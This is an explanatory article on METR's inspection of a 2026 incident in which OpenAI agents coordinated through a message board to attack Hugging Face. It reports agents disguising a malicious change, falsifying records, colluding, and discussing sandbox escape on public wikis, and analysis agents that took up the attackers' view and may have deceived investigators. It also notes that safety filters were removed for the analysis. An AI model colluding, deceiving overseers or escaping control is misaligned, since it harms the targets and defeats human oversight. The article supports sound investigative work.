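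It is harder to correct for GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a misleading description, but the analysis agent's account didn't make the malice or deception clear. When the team asked a second analysis agent to review this, it replied that the first account might have been too harsh, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. The second opinion made the error worse, probably because the second agent had the same tendency.

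Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous", and Greenblatt jokingly called the whole exercise a "slop-vestigation". Both were describing their own work, and their frankness helps a reader decide which findings to trust. The model's bias doesn't affect a count of messages that match a fixed pattern, but it does affect an account of an agent's motives, especially if no person read the surrounding passages.

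METR also couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the analysis agents. It had no specific evidence of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR worried that reading about agents that cooperated might encourage the analysis agents to cooperate too. A second judge from another company would have been a safeguard, but METR doesn't say whether OpenAI would have allowed one.

Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reports that Hugging Face did use another company's model to analyse its own records of the attack. Commercial models had refused to process real attack data, so the company ran GLM 5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. The data never left the company, and the model had played no part in the attack. METR's team met similar refusals until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. Anyone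 preparing for such an investigation should find out in advance which models will process the evidence.

### What readers got

The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased others, labeled them as paraphrases, and put angle brackets around any part whose meaning it wasn't sure of. It left out one passage because a paraphrase would have suggested more certainty than METR had. METR was careful, but readers can't compare a paraphrase with the original, and the wording can make an agent seem more or less calculating.

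OpenAI also removed details of how the computers reset and how it had trained and used the main model, along with several quantities that would reveal the scale of its experiments. The report opens with a statement that these cuts removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. The statement is more useful than most because METR also marks many of the cuts where they occur.

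Leaving the premises also caused problems. The team couldn't establish which agent had written one of the quoted passages. For another story, it had to piece a message together from two fragments, and it couldn't confirm that the agent had done what it said it would. A reviewer who can't take the data away should record the transcript, position and surrounding text of every quotation before leaving, and mark which stories a person has checked.

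### The objections and the replies

Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the inspection covered only a small part of the incident, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems reveals more about how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. His criticism is unlikely to come from hostility, since Redwood's chief scientist took part in the inspection. METR listed the later compromise among the things it wasn't allowed to examine.

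Shlegeris is right about severity, but the narrow period was less of a problem for studying how the agents cooperated, because most of the activity behind the Hugging Face attack fell within it. It still weakened the evidence on cooperation. OpenAI copied the message board a week after the period ended, and the team had no transcripts from that week to check whether agents with administrator rights had altered the board.

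OpenAI's report covers the longer period, though in less depth. It traces the first agent messages to May and describes an alert on 27 June. Staff connected the alert with an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes these missed signs its main point. OpenAI's admissions are more believable because they are damaging, but the outside team couldn't verify them. It hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and OpenAI's response was out of scope. Agreement between the two reports is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because OpenAI drew on the team's findings, and the team relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the attack.

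OpenAI's power to redact raises a further doubt, which METR states in a footnote. METR depends on good relations with AI companies and doesn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. It says these considerations influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions. Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure, because access matters more to METR than a fee.

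Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, rejects trade secrecy as a reason for such tight limits. She told The Indian Express that inspectors can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. The comparison works well for access, but METR had to negotiate without the legal powers that inspectors in those industries can usually rely on.

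An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. METR also praises the precedent, because OpenAI twice invited the team back when the data proved inadequate, raised its limits on model use tenfold, and handed over more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. METR defends the use of an implicated model by saying that the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI. This is true of the six days the team had, but more people or more time would have allowed far more checking by hand.

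The inspection is strong evidence that the agents cooperated on a large scale and falsified some of their records, because both claims rest on material from many separate transcripts. It is weaker evidence about the agents' motives and about how rarely they tried to deceive people, because the team relied on the analysis agents' interpretations for both.

### Records that OpenAI didn't hold

Hugging Face had its own evidence, which OpenAI couldn't redact. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed the intrusion on "an autonomous AI agent system" and said that the company had detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. Hugging Face published a longer timeline on 27 July, with times to the minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9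 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs that the attackers had left on a rented computer outside OpenAI.

The two investigations agree on when the attack ended. Hugging Face reports that it cut off access on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts show agents losing access that day. This agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement between METR's report and OpenAI's, because it draws on evidence from both sides of the attack.

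The accounts differ on when the attack began. The first action Hugging Face recovered came about two days before the early morning of 11 July, when METR dates the first serious breach, probably because the recovered logs include preparations on the rented computer. Neither date is wrong, but a report that gives either one as the start of the attack should explain what it counts as the beginning.

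They also describe the attacker differently. Hugging Face wrote of a single autonomous agent driven by several OpenAI models, while METR found about 700 separate agents. To the target, thousands of fast actions through shared accounts and computers can look like the work of one system. OpenAI's records were needed to establish how many agents took part and how they divided the work. Hugging Face's records show what reached its systems, which an agent may report incorrectly.

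On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the discovery of another message board used by OpenAI agents, this time on public wikis (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks on one German wiki. Because the wikis were public, the researchers could read and quote the messages without OpenAI's permission.

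Such traces are hard to interpret without the operator's log. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, but anyone can write that on a wiki. The 3,700 names may not correspond to 3,700 agents either, since an agent can use several names or borrow another's. METR had the same doubt about the names on the July board and could resolve it only after it had nearly all the transcripts. The agents' task is also unclear from outside. Ars Technica thinks OpenAI was probably testing the agents' hacking abilities, while Willison describes a benchmark for web research. The instructions at the start of a single transcript could show what the task was.
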